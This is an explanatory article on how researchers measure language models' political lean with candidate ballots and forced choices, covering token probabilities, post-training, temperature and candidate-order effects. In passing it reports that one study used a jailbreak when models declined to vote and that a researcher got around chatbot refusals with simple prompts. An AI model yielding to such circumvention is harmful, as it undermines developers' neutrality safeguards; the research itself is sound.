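# Political bias of language models in voting simulations and forced choices between named candidates

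## What it means for a language model to vote

Researchers often study political bias in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by holding a mock election. They ask a model to vote, or to pick one of two named politicians, then repeat the question and count the answers. For example, during the 2024 American presidential campaign, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai et al., 2024) sent models a message that began "You're invited to the 2024 US presidential election." The message told the model to vote and gave the only two acceptable replies, one naming Donald Trump and the other Joe Biden. Both replies were in JSON, a format that programs can easily read. A model that complies sends back one short line containing the word "vote" and a name, and a script adds one to that candidate's total.

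When a citizen votes for a candidate, an observer can usually assume that the citizen preferred that candidate, or at least disliked the other more. An observer can't assume the same of a language model that votes by writing a line of JSON. How to interpret that line depends on how the model came to write it and exactly what the researcher asked.

### From tokens to a name

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains in a short primer. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formal version,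 in which the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The bar means "given": each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

The ballot instruction specifies the format of the reply, so the opening bracket, the word "vote" and the colon are all close to certain. The vote is decided at the next token, where the software picks one of two first names. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.55 and "Donald" 0.45. Once the software has picked one, the surname is almost certain. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The name then also depends on that reasoning, but the model still produces the reply one token at a time.

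The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, stresses that a base model treats even an instruction as text to complete. Given the ballot, it may well finish the line with a name, and this "vote" is a guess about how such a document continues. It may also add a third candidate or carry on with a news report about the election.

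Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of instructions with suitable replies, which adjusts all of its internal numbers. People then rank alternative replies, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Automated ratings can replace some of the human ones. The developer uses the second model's scores to make the preferred kinds of reply much more probable. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the type used in public chatbots.

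Post-training affects the vote in two ways. An instruction-tuned model is far more likely to vote in the requested format. Post-training can also shift the odds between "Joe" and "Donald", perhaps for reasons that have little to do with elections, if the raters happened to reward a tone or a set of values associated with one side in the training text. Researchers who have the versions of a model from before and after post-training can give both the same ballot and see whether the odds moved, as Potter and colleagues did with three models. The comparison is slightly awkward because only the post-trained version is answering a question in any ordinary sense.

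### Why assistants decline, and what forcing does

Developers also use post-training to teach assistants not to take sides. In the Model Spec, a rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) instructs them to respond to contested moral questions by default with the relevant context, without taking a stance. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, and the recommended reply begins "I don't have any opinions on that". OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and an assistant should not interfere with it.

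Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly argues in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that a model that unfairly advantages certain views fails to respect the user's independence. The company therefore rewards Claude in training for discussing political parties, abortion or gun control without giving personal opinions, and for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also places explicit instructions on neutrality ahead of every conversation on its Claude.ai website, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). OpenAI made a comparable commitment before the American midterm elections in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

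Models are trained both to follow instructions and to stay politically neutral, but a model told to vote for a candidate cannot do both. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias to include both presenting a political opinion as the model's own and declining to engage with a political question without a valid justification. Declining to vote looks easy to justify under those definitions. A count of votes therefore partly measures which kind of training had the stronger effect, and that can differ between two models with the same political tendencies.

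The Model Spec contains an example of this conflict. A user insists that the assistant must pick a side in a debate, or the user will suffer for it. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers "YES". The model generates that word from token probabilities, as it does any other, so a lean toward one side could still affect the answer even though the reply presents it as chance. A script that counts answers would record a yes and discard the remark about the coin.

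A *forced choice* is a question that accepts only the listed answers and offers no way to decline. A *candidate ballot* is a prompt that asks the model to vote for one of two or more named politicians; the 2024 ballot is also a forced choice. A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines to choose even though the prompt did not offer that option. An *abstention option* is a listed answer that lets the model decline, such as "neither" or "prefer not to say". Researchers distinguish a listed "neither" from "I can't vote" because only the first follows the prompt, though a reader may take them to mean much the same thing.

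*FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of American voters, asks the model for the probabilities that a voter would choose Trump, choose Kamala Harris, or "vote for another candidate or not vote at all". The third option, the only one that includes abstention, puts a committed Green voter in the same category as someone who stays at home on election day. It also describes what an imagined citizen would do, so it doesn't give the model a way to stay out of politics.

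Researchers disagree about whether forcing a model to choose is legitimate. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the practice on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four permitted answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Researchers commonly tell the model that it must pick one of the four. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model would not take a side by default, the side it takes when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. They also point out that neutrality is a coherent position on a proposition, even though the test counts it as an invalid answer.

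Defenders of forced choices reply, roughly, that neutrality training changes only a model's surface behaviour and that forcing a choice reveals the biases beneath it. Röttger and colleagues quote one paper that describes its prompt as giving the model freedom to show its inherent biases. The defenders are partly right, because a trained disclaimer does not prove that the associations behind it are balanced, and those associations could affect other work, such as summaries and essays, where no disclaimer appears. But their defence assumes that the same tendency shapes both the forced pick and the summary, an empirical claim that researchers cannot test with a ballot alone.

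### Three tasks called voting

Researchers use "vote" for at least three different requests. They may ask a model for its own vote, the vote of a person described in the prompt, or advice on how a user should vote.

In the 2024 ballot, the model is asked for its own vote, and the prompt gives it no character to play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the model's own vote is the Assistant's vote, and a prompt can unintentionally bring out a different character. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) raises this worry about his own experiment, in which the prompt invites the model to an election in "a virtual world". He suspects that the invitation steers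 the model towards answering as a person, since people are the ones who vote. The task can measure how probable each name is under a particular wording, for whatever character that wording brings out, but it cannot establish that the choice reflects an opinion, or that the model would treat the two candidates differently in a conversation where nobody asked it to vote.

In a simulated vote, the model answers as a voter described in the prompt. This description is called a *persona*. *FlockVote*, for instance, instructs the model to assume the role of an American citizen with the details in an attached profile. The answers can often be compared with polls of how real people who fit the profile voted. If the profile describes a retired rancher and registered Republican, the answer "Trump" is evidence that the model has learned something about such ranchers, not that it leans towards Trump.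 A political slant would have to appear as a gap between the simulated votes and the real ones, but such a gap could also arise because the model has learned too little about the group.

Votes cast under a vague persona can't be checked against polls. Ricciuti also had models vote as "a very intelligent and knowledgeable person" and as a very stupid and ignorant one. No poll reports how those two groups vote, so the answers can show only which candidate the model associates with intelligence or stupidity. That stereotype need not match the model's vote when it has no persona.

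A language model can also be asked to advise people on how to vote, which differs from predicting their votes. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and had it recommend a party to each person. Social background and party loyalty help predict how someone will vote, but the researchers left them out because they were asking which party the person *should* choose given those views. The model thus did the job of a *voting advice application*, a questionnaire that matches a voter's policy answers to parties or candidates. Such recommendations can be checked against the parties' actual positions, and if a model recommended one party more often than those positions justify, the bias could directly affect real elections.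 The recommendations do not show which party the model would choose for itself. The check also depends on the issues and the matching rule, and voters have reasons for choosing a party that these three issues don't cover.

Without contradicting itself, a single model could name Biden as its own vote, Trump as the vote of a simulated Republican rancher, and Trump as the best match for a user who wants lower taxes and tighter borders.

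### One answer and a general lean

In the following chapters, a *lean* is a model's tendency to favour one political side across many prompts, tasks and users. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. This demanding definition separates a consistent tendency from a single choice of candidate, which a headline such as "chatbot votes Democrat" conflates.

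Each time a language model answers a ballot, it makes one pick from a set of probabilities. A hundred answers to the same ballot give a good estimate of how often the model names each candidate in reply to that exact text. Because the answers all come from the same probabilities, they are not like the votes of a hundred people, and collecting more of them reveals little about how the model would answer a ballot with different wording. To find that out, a researcher has to vary details that should not affect the choice, such as the order of the names, the phrasing of the question or the format of the reply.

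Researchers can also test a model on tasks other than ballots, such as policy questions, essays or summaries. Sound tests on different tasks can give different results. Anthropic's method, for example, sends a model matched requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an argument in favour of a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican counterpart, and compares the quality of the help. A model could serve both requests equally well and still name the same candidate on every ballot. A model's answers may also depend on whether the user sounds conservative or progressive. This is called *sycophancy* when the model gives the answer it expects the user to want.

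The case for a general lean is strong if the model favors the same side through all these changes. Otherwise, its answers may have a more local cause. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) points to research suggesting that a model's choices may reflect rules of thumb triggered by the context, not purely stable internal preferences. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", which describe how a model behaves in a particular use and rest on tests close to that use. It is still an open question whether today's models have one stable lean.

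A forced choice can understate or exaggerate a model's political lean. If a hypothetical model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.55 and "Donald" 0.45, and the software always picks the more probable token, a hundred ballots produce a hundred votes for Biden. A model that favored "Joe" by a thousand to one would produce the same tally. Under the same setting, a model with no political preference can also produce a landslide if it has a slight tendency to pick the first name listed and the researcher never swaps their order.

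A voting test can also miss a model's political lean. A model may refuse every ballot, as its developer intended, and still write warmer summaries of one party's programme. If a model nearly always picks the first name and the researcher alternates the order, its votes will split about evenly whether or not it favours a side in other tasks. The Political Compass Test can have a similar problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that when the smallest models score near the centre, it is often because the content of the questions barely affected their answers, not because they hold moderate views.

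## The two-candidate ballot, step by step

Potter and colleagues based their ballot on the presidential race as it stood before Biden withdrew on July 21, 2024. They gave it to 18 instruction-tuned models. Six were closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. The other twelve were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These ranged from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Chat to Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers released in 2023.

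Each model voted 100 times in the required JSON format. The prompt listed Trump first in half the runs and Biden first in the other half, to offset any tendency to pick the first name. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for the closed models and 0.7 for the open ones. A lower temperature makes a model give its more probable answer more often, so an open model would produce a more lopsided count than a closed model with the same mild preference. Federico Ricciuti and Cesare Scalia, who reran the ballot in January 2025 for Hugging Face's *Left-Wing leaning of LLMs*, say they are not sure why the settings differ.

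Biden received 1,758 of the 1,800 votes. Sixteen of the 18 models named him in all 100 runs, while Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 named him in 74 and Alpaca in 84.

That total overstates the amount of evidence, because each model answered the same prompt repeatedly and several of the models are closely related. Vicuna, WizardLM and MythoMax all derive from Meta's Llama 2 family, which is also on the list, and Stanford trained Alpaca on replies written by an OpenAI model. The experiment therefore covers fewer than 18 independent cases.

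### Two wordings of the ballot

Five of the models refused the original ballot more than half the time: GPT-4-Turbo, the three Claude models and Solar, from the Korean company Upstage. For these five, Potter and colleagues changed the opening to "In a virtual world, you're invited to this US presidential election" and kept the reply instructions almost the same. With this change, every model voted on every run.

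The new opening may steer the model towards answering as a person, and it also drops the year. Without the year, an election between Biden and Trump could be the one in 2020, which Biden won. A model trained mostly on text from before 2024 had seen a result only for that election, so some of its votes for Biden could reflect recall more than preference. The original wording includes "2024", but the model may still associate the two names with the 2020 result.

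All five models that received the "virtual world" ballot voted for Biden every time. Gemini Pro 1.0 and Alpaca, the only two models that ever chose Trump, received the original ballot. The fictional setting might have pushed votes towards Biden, or the five models might have voted the same way under either wording. Giving both ballots to the same models would help separate these explanations, although a model that mostly refuses the original would leave few votes to compare. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have influenced the votes, and they then asked the models about the candidates' policies as a more natural test.

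In their rerun for Hugging Face, Ricciuti and Scalia removed the mismatch by using the "virtual world" wording for every model. Llama-3.3-70B and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 each gave Biden 100 votes out of 100. Mistral Large gave him 99, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave him 85 and refused the rest. Trump received one vote in total. So the landslide does not depend on mixing two prompts. The rerun can't show what effect the fictional setting had, though, because every model was given that setting.

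Ricciuti and Scalia also asked GPT-4o to think step by step before voting. In some replies, the model weighed the candidates' records. In one, it wrote that it would choose at random and that the vote reflected no political standpoint, then named Biden. The answers they print all end with the same vote, whatever reasoning comes before it. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the model picked a candidate.

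### Before and after post-training

Potter and colleagues gave the ballot to the base versions of three open models as well, at the same temperature as the tuned versions.

| Model | Base version: Biden–Trump | Instruction-tuned version: Biden–Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 85–15 | 100–0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B (Mistral AI) | 47–53 | 100–0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100–0 | 100–0 |

The difference is most striking in Mixtral, whose base version split its votes almost evenly and whose tuned version never chose Trump. This suggests that post-training can produce a strong preference where there was almost none. Potter and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the lean towards Biden, and the tone of the models' answers about policy changed in the same direction.

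The Llama result is harder to interpret. The base version chose Biden 50 to 0 when the ballot listed him first, and 35 to 15 when it listed Trump first. It therefore had some tendency to pick the first name, which no longer appeared in the tuned version's votes. Part of Biden's gain may come from losing that tendency, without any change in how the model treats the two men.

Qwen's base version already voted for Biden every time, so a unanimous vote does not require post-training. Because the count could not rise any further, the table cannot show whether post-training strengthened the preference, left it unchanged or weakened it slightly.

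Three pairs of models are too few to settle the matter. Only two pairs showed any change, and if post-training shifted votes in a random direction, both would favor Biden one time in four. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, and Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which component raised the count.

Later studies, which used policy questions instead of a ballot, mostly found a change in the same direction. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), the base models had total bias scores around zero, and instruction tuning moved all three open-weight families to the left. The shift was significant but not extreme, as even the most biased models were in the middle of the left-libertarian quadrant of the political map.

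*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans. On this evidence, post-training makes a model's answers more ideologically consistent, which would also make a unanimous ballot more likely.

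At least some of the gap may come from noise in the base models' answers. Base models often write incoherent text or ignore instructions, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that this noise could hide an existing bias. Post-training might then be politically neutral and simply make the bias easier to measure. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* dropped the base version of Mistral Nemo from its comparison because the model answered "Support" to every survey question when "Support" came first and "Oppose" to every question when "Oppose" came first. Averaged over the two orders, its answers would have looked perfectly moderate.

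Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the training data also leans left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies documents in several public datasets. In Dolma, a pre-training dataset, 3.84% of documents lean left and 1.85% lean right, a ratio of about two to one. Political documents are rarer but more skewed in a post-training dataset of example replies, where 2.27% lean left and 0.36% lean right, or about six to one. These figures make it plausible that post-training shifts models leftward, but they don't establish it, because document counts don't measure how much each document changes the model.

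Such an effect can arise without a deliberate plan. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that the people who rate replies may apply the norms of their own culture or choose what they believe their employer wants.

Post-training also teaches models to stay neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models' political stances with politicians' social media posts and accepts neutral answers. After instruction tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, from zero to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. Among the remaining answers, consistency, measured as agreement, rose by about seven points for Qwen and four for Llama, and hardly changed for Gemma. A two-candidate ballot would turn each neutral answer into a vote or a refusal, so it could miss much of what post-training changed.

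### Harris against Trump

After Biden withdrew, Potter and colleagues repeated the vote with Kamala Harris as the Democratic candidate. They used a partly new set of 11 models, including Grok-2 Beta from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99 | 1 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 100 | 0 |
| Claude-2.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude-Instant-1.2 | 99 | 1 |
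| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 99 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Grok-2 Beta | 100 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8×22B-Instruct | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 100 | 0 |
| Solar-10.7B-Instruct | 100 | 0 |

Harris received 1,097 of the 1,100 votes. Four of the models had also voted in the Biden contest, and they gave Harris only two fewer of their 400 votes than they had given Biden. The earlier result was therefore not peculiar to Biden. The votes for Harris are also harder to explain as recall of a past winner, since she had never won a presidential election. But Trump was on both ballots, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for Democrats from an aversion to Trump.

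Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) found much less agreement among a larger group of models in *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models*. In October 2024, they asked each model ten times whom it would vote for, with the options in random order. If a model gave no usable answer, they tried again with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. Of the models with results for this question, 26 (76%) chose the Democrat more often than Trump, including 12 that chose the Democrat every time. Five favored Trump.

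One of those five, Gemini 1.5 Pro, voted for the Republican in every run. Potter and colleagues had recorded the opposite result from a model of the same name, which voted for Harris 100 times out of 100. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the prompts were different and Google may have updated the model between the experiments.

Yang and colleagues also found that newer models leaned less towards the Democrats. On their scale, +1 means a model always votes for the Democrat and −1 means it always votes for the Republican. The estimated average stayed above 0.5 for models released up to March 2024, then fell to about 0.2 for those released by September. Larger models tended to lean further towards the Democrats, so increasing model size alone does not explain the decline.

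### Models of 2025 and 2026

The near-unanimous Democratic result no longer holds across the leading models. In the largest recent test, which had models give voting advice, an OpenAI model overwhelmingly recommended Democrats and a Grok model overwhelmingly recommended Republicans. But the evidence on how 2026 models would themselves vote between Harris and Trump comes only from informal polls, and no known study has repeated the original hundred-run ballot on them.

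In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. It told them, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten. GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

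Those percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. The main sample had 479 races, and Convovo asked each model about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and recommended a Democrat 1,082 times. Grok refused 375 times and recommended a Republican 952 times. With refusals included, GPT still recommended Democrats in about 75% of its answers, and Grok still recommended Republicans in about 66%.

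Web search may account for some of it. Convovo's prompt named the race but not the candidates, and the models looked them up. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. Convovo later switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, which made the prompt much more like the 2024 ballot. According to 林, Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, this comparison alone cannot show that losing search caused the refusals.

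Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that the researchers found additional instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. The 92% figure therefore describes Grok together with its search results and whatever those instructions contained, so we shouldn't attribute all of it to the model's training.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the same question. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around those refusals and that the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

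Grok had apparently favored Democrats a year earlier. On election day in November 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, showed it sample ballots from Virginia, New Jersey and New York City and asked whom to vote for. Grok recommended Democrats. However, the group asked only one question per ballot, and when a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) tried it, Grok recommended no specific candidate for Virginia or New York. Together with Grok-2's hundred votes for Harris, the MRC results hint at a real change between versions, but the prompts and tools differed too much to measure it.

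The informal polls come from the website of the company Opper, where several models answer the same question. In Opper's *Trump or Harris*, six models cast one vote each and split evenly. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 chose Harris. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose Trump. Gemini wrote that it had picked an option only to satisfy the required JSON format, and Sonar Pro wrote that it would have stayed neutral if the format had allowed it. Trump was the first option, so the order of the options could explain both of these votes.

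The answers also change from poll to poll. In a different Opper discussion, Gemini 3.1 Pro voted for Harris, again after describing itself as neutral. The older Grok 3 chose Harris in an Opper poll where Sonar Pro picked Trump on the grounds that he had already won the election. Grok 4.1 Fast was more consistent and also chose Trump over Biden, although Biden appeared as "sleepy Joe" in that Opper question. When Opper offered four newer models a choice between Gavin Newsom, JD Vance and abstaining, all four, including Grok 4.3, abstained.

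## How probabilities and candidate order become vote counts

A model that names Biden in all 100 runs may favour his name overwhelmingly or only slightly. The temperature and the order of the names affect how well the count measures the strength of that preference, even when the researcher swaps the order in half the runs.

### From log-odds to a vote share

A language model first computes a score for every possible next token. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each one by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that only two answers, A and B, have any real chance. Then only the difference between their scores, d, matters, and the probability of A is

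P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, d is the *log-odds* of A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. When d is 0, A and B are equally likely, and each increase of 1 in d multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7.

A model that gives "Joe" a probability of 0.55 and "Donald" 0.45 has a d of 0.2. The table compares it with a model whose d is 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1.

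| Temperature | Votes for A if d = 0.2 | Votes for A if d = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53% | 91% |
| 1 | 55% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the likeliest answer, and the two models become indistinguishable. A vote share depends on both d and T, so someone who doesn't know the temperature can't calculate the strength of the preference from the share.

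The formula is exact only if the model decides its vote at a single token. When a model reasons before it answers, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the reasoning often determines which name follows. The name's probability can then be close to 1 in every run, even if different runs end with different names, so the researcher has to count complete replies.

In practice, the temperature often makes less difference than the first column suggests. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, with the temperature at 0.7 wherever he could set it. He then repeated the experiment at 0.1, with longer replies and without the closing instruction to pick an answer. The conversational models' results hardly changed. If most of the gaps between their options had been as small as 0.2, the lower temperature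 should have made the scores more extreme, so many of the gaps were probably already large.

### What a unanimous vote establishes

At a temperature of 1, a model that assigns Biden a 55% probability would almost never produce a unanimous count. The chance of 100 Biden votes in a row is 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. A unanimous count at this temperature is therefore evidence of a strong preference for one name over the other, at least under that prompt.

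If the model names the other candidate with probability p, the chance that it never does so in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. So the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.03, and d is at least about 3.5.

The bound is a little weaker for the 2024 ballot because Potter and colleagues split the 100 runs between two candidate orders, so each exact text received only 50 votes. If all 50 votes are identical, the upper bound on the other candidate's probability is about 6%. For the closed models, which ran at a temperature of 1, that means a d of at least 2.8. The open models ran at 0.7, which lowers the minimum d to about 1.9, so such a model could still name Trump in roughly one run in eight at a temperature of 1. These are minimum values, and the true preferences may have been much stronger.

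More runs would tighten the bound for the same text, but they can reveal little about how a model answers when the options are reordered. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,700 exam questions, first eight times with the options in the same order and then in eight different orders. Twelve models designed to choose from a list gave the same answer to 92–100% of the questions in all eight identical runs. When the order changed, they gave at least one wrong answer to 23–64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

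General-purpose models changed their answers too. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer to 170 of the 1,700 questions, but its number of correct answers rose by only six. Gains and losses almost cancelled out, as opposite changes can in a pooled vote. These questions test knowledge, so the figures may not apply to political choices.

A model's strong preference for one word over another also doesn't necessarily reflect a strong political commitment. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it had identified the favoured option but always chose it instead of matching the percentages. It also answered "heads"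 to 85% of requests for a coin flip, and chose 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

Across the tasks in which Jang and colleagues specified the percentages, the gap between the two highest scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, in the same units as d. Under the formula, a gap of 14 gives a 70–30 split only at a temperature of nearly 17, and the highest setting available was 2. A d of 3.5 is therefore unremarkable for an instruction-tuned model, since GPT-4o produced larger gaps between answers with no political content.

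Post-training seems to be largely responsible for concentrating probability on one answer. Jang and colleagues gradually added the changes from instruction tuning to a base Qwen model, and the probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found a similar sharpening on mathematics problems. The tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token, but it solved the problems about as often when the researchers forced it to begin with a different one.

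Sharpening could also explain some of the changes between base and tuned models in the 2024 ballot. Llama 3's base version already favoured Biden, so sharpening alone could have made the tuned version unanimous. It explains Mixtral's result less well, because the base version was split almost evenly and sharpening could have produced a landslide for either candidate.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the Trump–Biden ballot and, separately, the instruction "Randomly choose: Trump or Biden," shuffling the order of the names. GPT-4o favoured Biden on both tasks. On the random task, it chose him almost every time at a temperature of 0 and more than half the time at 1.5, with 1,000 calls at each setting. At least part of its preference for his name therefore appears even when the prompt doesn't ask for a vote.

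Vo and colleagues then repeated each question 30 times within one conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers. Its random choices evened out, but it kept voting for Biden, which they interpret as a sign of a genuine preference. A simpler possibility is that the model was keeping its answers consistent with the conversation. Repeatedly answering "Biden" conflicts with a request for random choices but is consistent with having already voted for him.

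### How the order of the names enters the count

Many models tend to pick an option because of its place in the list. Let c be the *candidate effect*, the log-odds in favour of A without any influence from order, and let b be the *order effect*, the log-odds a candidate gains from coming first. Then d is c + b when A comes first and c − b when A comes second. The next table shows the votes for A at a temperature of 1 when c is 0.5.

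| Order effect b | A first | A second | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% |

In the last row, a researcher who always lists the same candidate first would report a landslide for that candidate. Balancing the order avoids this mistake, but the resulting 52% looks neutral even though the model has the same preference for A that gives 62% in the first row. The result is so close to 50% because the researcher averages one percentage near 100% and one near 0%, and a difference of 0.5 in the log-odds hardly changes either of them.

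Averaging the log-odds from the two candidate orders instead recovers the model's underlying preference. In the last row, the log-odds of 3.5 and −2.5 average to 0.5. Anyone can do this calculation if the researcher publishes the counts for each order separately. It gives only a bound when one of the counts is unanimous, and it assumes that coming first helps both candidates equally.

Base Llama 3 is a real example. It voted for Biden 35–15 when the ballot listed Trump first and 50–0 when it listed Biden first. At the ballot's temperature of 0.7, these counts suggest a candidate effect of at least about 1.3 in Biden's favour and an order effect of at least about 0.7, though both figures are rough because 50 votes leave a wide margin of error. Still, the two counts show that the model favoured both Biden and the first name listed, which the 85–15 total could not show.

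A total near 50–50 is much more ambiguous than a unanimous one. Base Mixtral's 47–53 could come from a model with no preference between the candidates or from one that nearly always picks the first name. Ricciuti also switched the order in half of his runs and pooled the votes, so the even splits in his European ballots are ambiguous in the same way. If a model instead names Biden every time in both orders, the candidate effect must be larger than the order effect, so order cannot explain the 16 unanimous results of 2024.

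Order effects are also large enough to matter in recent models. The most direct political evidence comes from *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026). In that study, models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families answered as 3,268 real adults in Chile, France and Brazil, choosing between pairs of policy proposals at a temperature of 0. Swapping the order of the proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices. In France and Brazil, Gemma and Qwen tended to choose option A, and Ministral option B.

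The French and Brazilian data files also listed the real person's chosen proposal first, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have appeared to predict people well. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia avoided this problem by testing both orders. When they labelled the ends of the left–right scale on which French participants had placed themselves, the model's agreement with those participants rose by 12.1 percentage points in the original order but fell by 6.0 in the reversed order.

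Surveys with graded answers show similar effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the answer as text instead of a number, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was in a small model that may be unusually sensitive.

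According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36, which is on the authoritarian side of a scale from −10 to +10. Its average score over the original and reversed arrangements of answers and labels is zero.

The order effect can vary by model and question format, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points in one question format and towards the last by 23.3 points in a yes/no format. Most order effects in the other models were small. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a simple two-player game, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a named letter 35% of the time when it came first and 67% when it came second. Averaging the two orders gives 51%, which would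 conceal the effect.

The direction can also vary with the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated seven political science studies with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for listed options. Reversing the order changed the winner in about 9% of pairs in both studies that tested this, but not in the same direction. The scores it calculated from many pairs barely changed, with a correlation of 0.982 between the two orders. A candidate ballot contains only one pair, so such errors cannot average out.

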